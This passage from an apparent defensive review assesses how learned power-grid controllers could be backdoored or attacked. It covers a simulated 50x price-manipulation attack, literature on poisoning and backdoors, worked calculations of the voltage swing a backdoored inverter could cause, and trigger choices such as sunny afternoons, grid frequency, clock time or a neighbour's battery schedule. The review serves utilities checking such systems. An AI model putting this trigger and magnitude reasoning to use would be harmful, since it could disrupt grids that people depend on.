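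Their second attack changes one price as the aggregator sends it out and involves no poisoning. They simulated it on the university's microgrid, which has 13.4 megawatts of generation. When they multiplied the price by 50, customers cut their use sharply at the start of the event and resumed it at the end. On a 60-hertz system, the frequency would have risen to about 61.1 hertz and then fallen to about 58.9. The recommended limits for protective relays are about 59.5 and 60.5 hertz, so the relays could have disconnected generators. Normal prices were 1 to 2 dollars, so customer equipment that rejected offers above, for example, 10 dollars would have blocked this attack.

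### What nobody has shown

As of early October 2026, no published work appears to demonstrate planting a backdoor in a learned voltage or frequency controller during training. The closest match is *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025), which simulates attacks on a learned controller that keeps a microgrid's voltage and frequency stable. It lists "strategically triggered backdoors" and reward poisoning among its attacks, but describes the attacks as aimed at the measurements and commands of an already trained network. Changing those signals at a chosen moment doesn't require a backdoor in the policy.

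Many other studies feed false measurements to controllers that have no backdoor. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, changed demand and renewable-generation readings by at most 5 per cent. A learned voltage controller then pushed the grid outside its safe range by more than three times as much as model-based control did. The attacker needed only to query the controller and see the grid's state. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control* covers similar attacks on last-resort controllers that keep a grid stable. Taher and Sarwat (2026), in *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, simulated attacks on six cooperating inverters.

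These studies show that learned grid controllers can be fragile, but they don't show whether somebody could hide a backdoor in one. Chen, Arnold and colleagues assume that an attacker will find it hard to alter the policy because operators keep a secure copy. A secure copy protects the policy from intruders, but it doesn't help if the supplier put in a backdoor before delivery.

Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data Poisoning* that power-grid research has neglected poisoning because researchers assume that training is secure. Their review discusses nine studies of attacks on live inputs and eight of poisoning, so the claim of neglect rests on their judgement of the wider literature rather than on a count. Only one of the eight poisoning studies concerns a learned decision-maker, a program that sets energy prices, and the others target forecasts and detectors.

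Two further studies planted backdoors in models that diagnose faults. In *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*, Bai, Wang and Li (2022) attacked a model that identifies which line has failed in a simulated 68-bus system. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) report that their attack succeeded with 10 per cent of the training data poisoned. A false diagnosis can mislead an operator, but these models don't send commands to equipment.

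### How far one controller can move the voltage

A reviewer can limit the possible harm without knowing whether a backdoor exists. For a short line, the change in voltage is approximately

dV = (R dP + X dQ) / V,

where R and X are the line's resistance and reactance, and dP and dQ are the changes in active and reactive power.

**Worked example, with illustrative values.** An inverter can switch from absorbing 0.2 per unit of reactive power to supplying 0.2, a swing of 0.4. With X at 0.05 and V at 1, the voltage rises by

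0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 per unit.

A voltage of 1.00 rises to 1.02, inside the usual 5 per cent band, but a voltage of 1.04 rises to 1.06, outside it. A backdoor in this one inverter can therefore break the limit only when the feeder is already within 0.02 of it. A trigger that appears on sunny afternoons, when solar output pushes voltages up, would be more dangerous than one that appears at night.

The policy can lower the voltage further if it also controls active power. Suppose it can cut solar output by 0.5 per unit and R is 0.05. That cut lowers the voltage by another 0.025, so cutting solar output and absorbing reactive power together could lower it by 0.045, almost the full distance from nominal voltage to the lower limit.

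The voltage can change even more when several inverters run the same policy. Three at the end of the same line could move it by 0.06, enough to break the limit from a starting point of 1.00. The formula gives a change of 0.2 for ten inverters, but it is rough for changes that large, and protective equipment would start disconnecting things first. If the ten were spread over separate feeders that shared only a reactance of 0.005, the voltage on the shared part of the network would change by 0.02.

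The trigger also has to reach all the devices at about the same time. A false reading on one voltage sensor affects only one inverter, but frequency or clock time could trigger many devices at once, because frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid and every device can read the same clock. A volt-var policy rarely needs frequency or time as an input, so the reviewer can ask the supplier to remove both. Voltage is more local, though a fault or a large load can lower it along a whole feeder.

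A backdoor in one device may be enough to disrupt a group of cooperating devices. Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, planted a backdoor in one member of a team and disrupted the whole team, with a success rate of 91.6 per cent. The experiment used a computer game, so it only suggests what to test on a feeder. The formula also covers only the size of a single change. LBNL reports that attacks on one section of a feeder can cause local imbalances or oscillations, so a group of inverters needs an oscillation test too.

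For frequency controllers, the harm depends on how much power the controller commands relative to the size of the grid. If a large grid's frequency falls by 0.1 hertz for every 1,000 megawatts of lost supply, a controller that can switch 3 megawatts can move it by 0.0003 hertz. In the simulated university microgrid, a change of a few megawatts moved the frequency by more than 1 hertz. For demand response, the relevant power is the total load of all customers that respond to the same price.

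### The checks, applied to a volt-var policy

Suppose a utility is considering a learned policy that sets the reactive power of the inverters on a 33-bus feeder. The table lists the checks in order. The last column is a judgement based on what each check requires.

| Check | What it involves here | Feasible for a utility today |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | List who can influence each voltage, load and forecast | Yes |
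| Authority | Calculate the largest voltage change for one device and for all of them | Yes |
| Simulator | Compare it with a second power-flow program | Yes, if the supplier provides it |
| Reward | Recalculate losses and voltage penalties | Yes for in-house training; otherwise only with the supplier's logs |
| Data and forecasts | Check records by source; compare independent forecasts | Partly |
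| Supplier evidence | Obtain weights, training records and a rebuild | Only if the contract provides for it |
| Training pipeline | Sign files, require a second approver, archive records | Yes for in-house training |
| Search of the policy | Test a grid of inputs, or search for harmful sequences | Yes for a local policy; still research for a central one |
| Monitoring and fallback | Compare commands with a standard curve and switch to it | Yes |
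| Investigation | Keep inputs, commands and policy versions | Partly, because small devices store little |

**Triggers.** Customers can legitimately change the local voltage. If a neighbour's battery changes its output by 0.1 per unit and the resistance R is 0.05 per unit, the local voltage moves by 0.005 per unit. By charging and discharging on a schedule, the battery's owner could create a voltage pattern that acts as a trigger, without touching the utility's network. If the policy has a memory or reads past voltages, the reviewer should test voltage patterns slow enough to pass through the inverter's smoothing.

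An engineer can easily check a simulator's power-flow results at every training step by testing whether the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it, using the reactive power that the policy commanded. This check matters because an attack like Daze may work better on a feeder than on the tank. Voltage follows a change in reactive power almost at once, so random commands could lower the reward within one step, at least if the reward penalises every deviation or loss.

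If the policy or a planning program uses forecasts, the utility can check them against a second forecast, either bought from a vendor that uses different data or a simple one it builds itself. It calculates the plan from each forecast and looks for large differences in cost or voltage. Forecasts differ even without tampering, so the utility first has to measure the usual differences. Both forecasts could contain the same error if they use the same compromised weather service or solar data.

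A search for triggers can cover more of a policy's input space when the policy reads fewer inputs. If each inverter runs a local policy that reads its own voltage, active power and reactive power, testing every combination of 100 values of each takes a million evaluations, which a computer can do in seconds. A central policy that reads the voltage at all 33 buses of a network would need 20³³, or about 10⁴³, evaluations even at 20 values each. A utility can therefore ask for small local policies to make them searchable, though these may save less energy because they can't coordinate.

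Engineers can also compare a local policy with a volt-var curve, a fixed rule under which an inverter supplies reactive power when the voltage is low and absorbs more as it rises. They can check that the learned policy never does the opposite by a large margin. Even a clean policy will depart from the curve somewhat, since one that always matched it would offer no benefit over it.

**Monitoring and fallback.** The same curve can run beside the policy. An inverter can switch to it after an alarm without a connection to a control centre, and a false alarm only slightly increases power loss. The inverter should also enforce a reactive power limit separately from the learned policy. In the worked example, halving the permitted swing from 0.4 to 0.2 per unit would halve each inverter's largest voltage change to 0.01, so three inverters on the same line could change the voltage by 0.03 instead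 of 0.06. A lower limit also leaves the inverters less able to correct a voltage that really is too low or too high, so the utility has to check the limit against the feeder's worst ordinary days.
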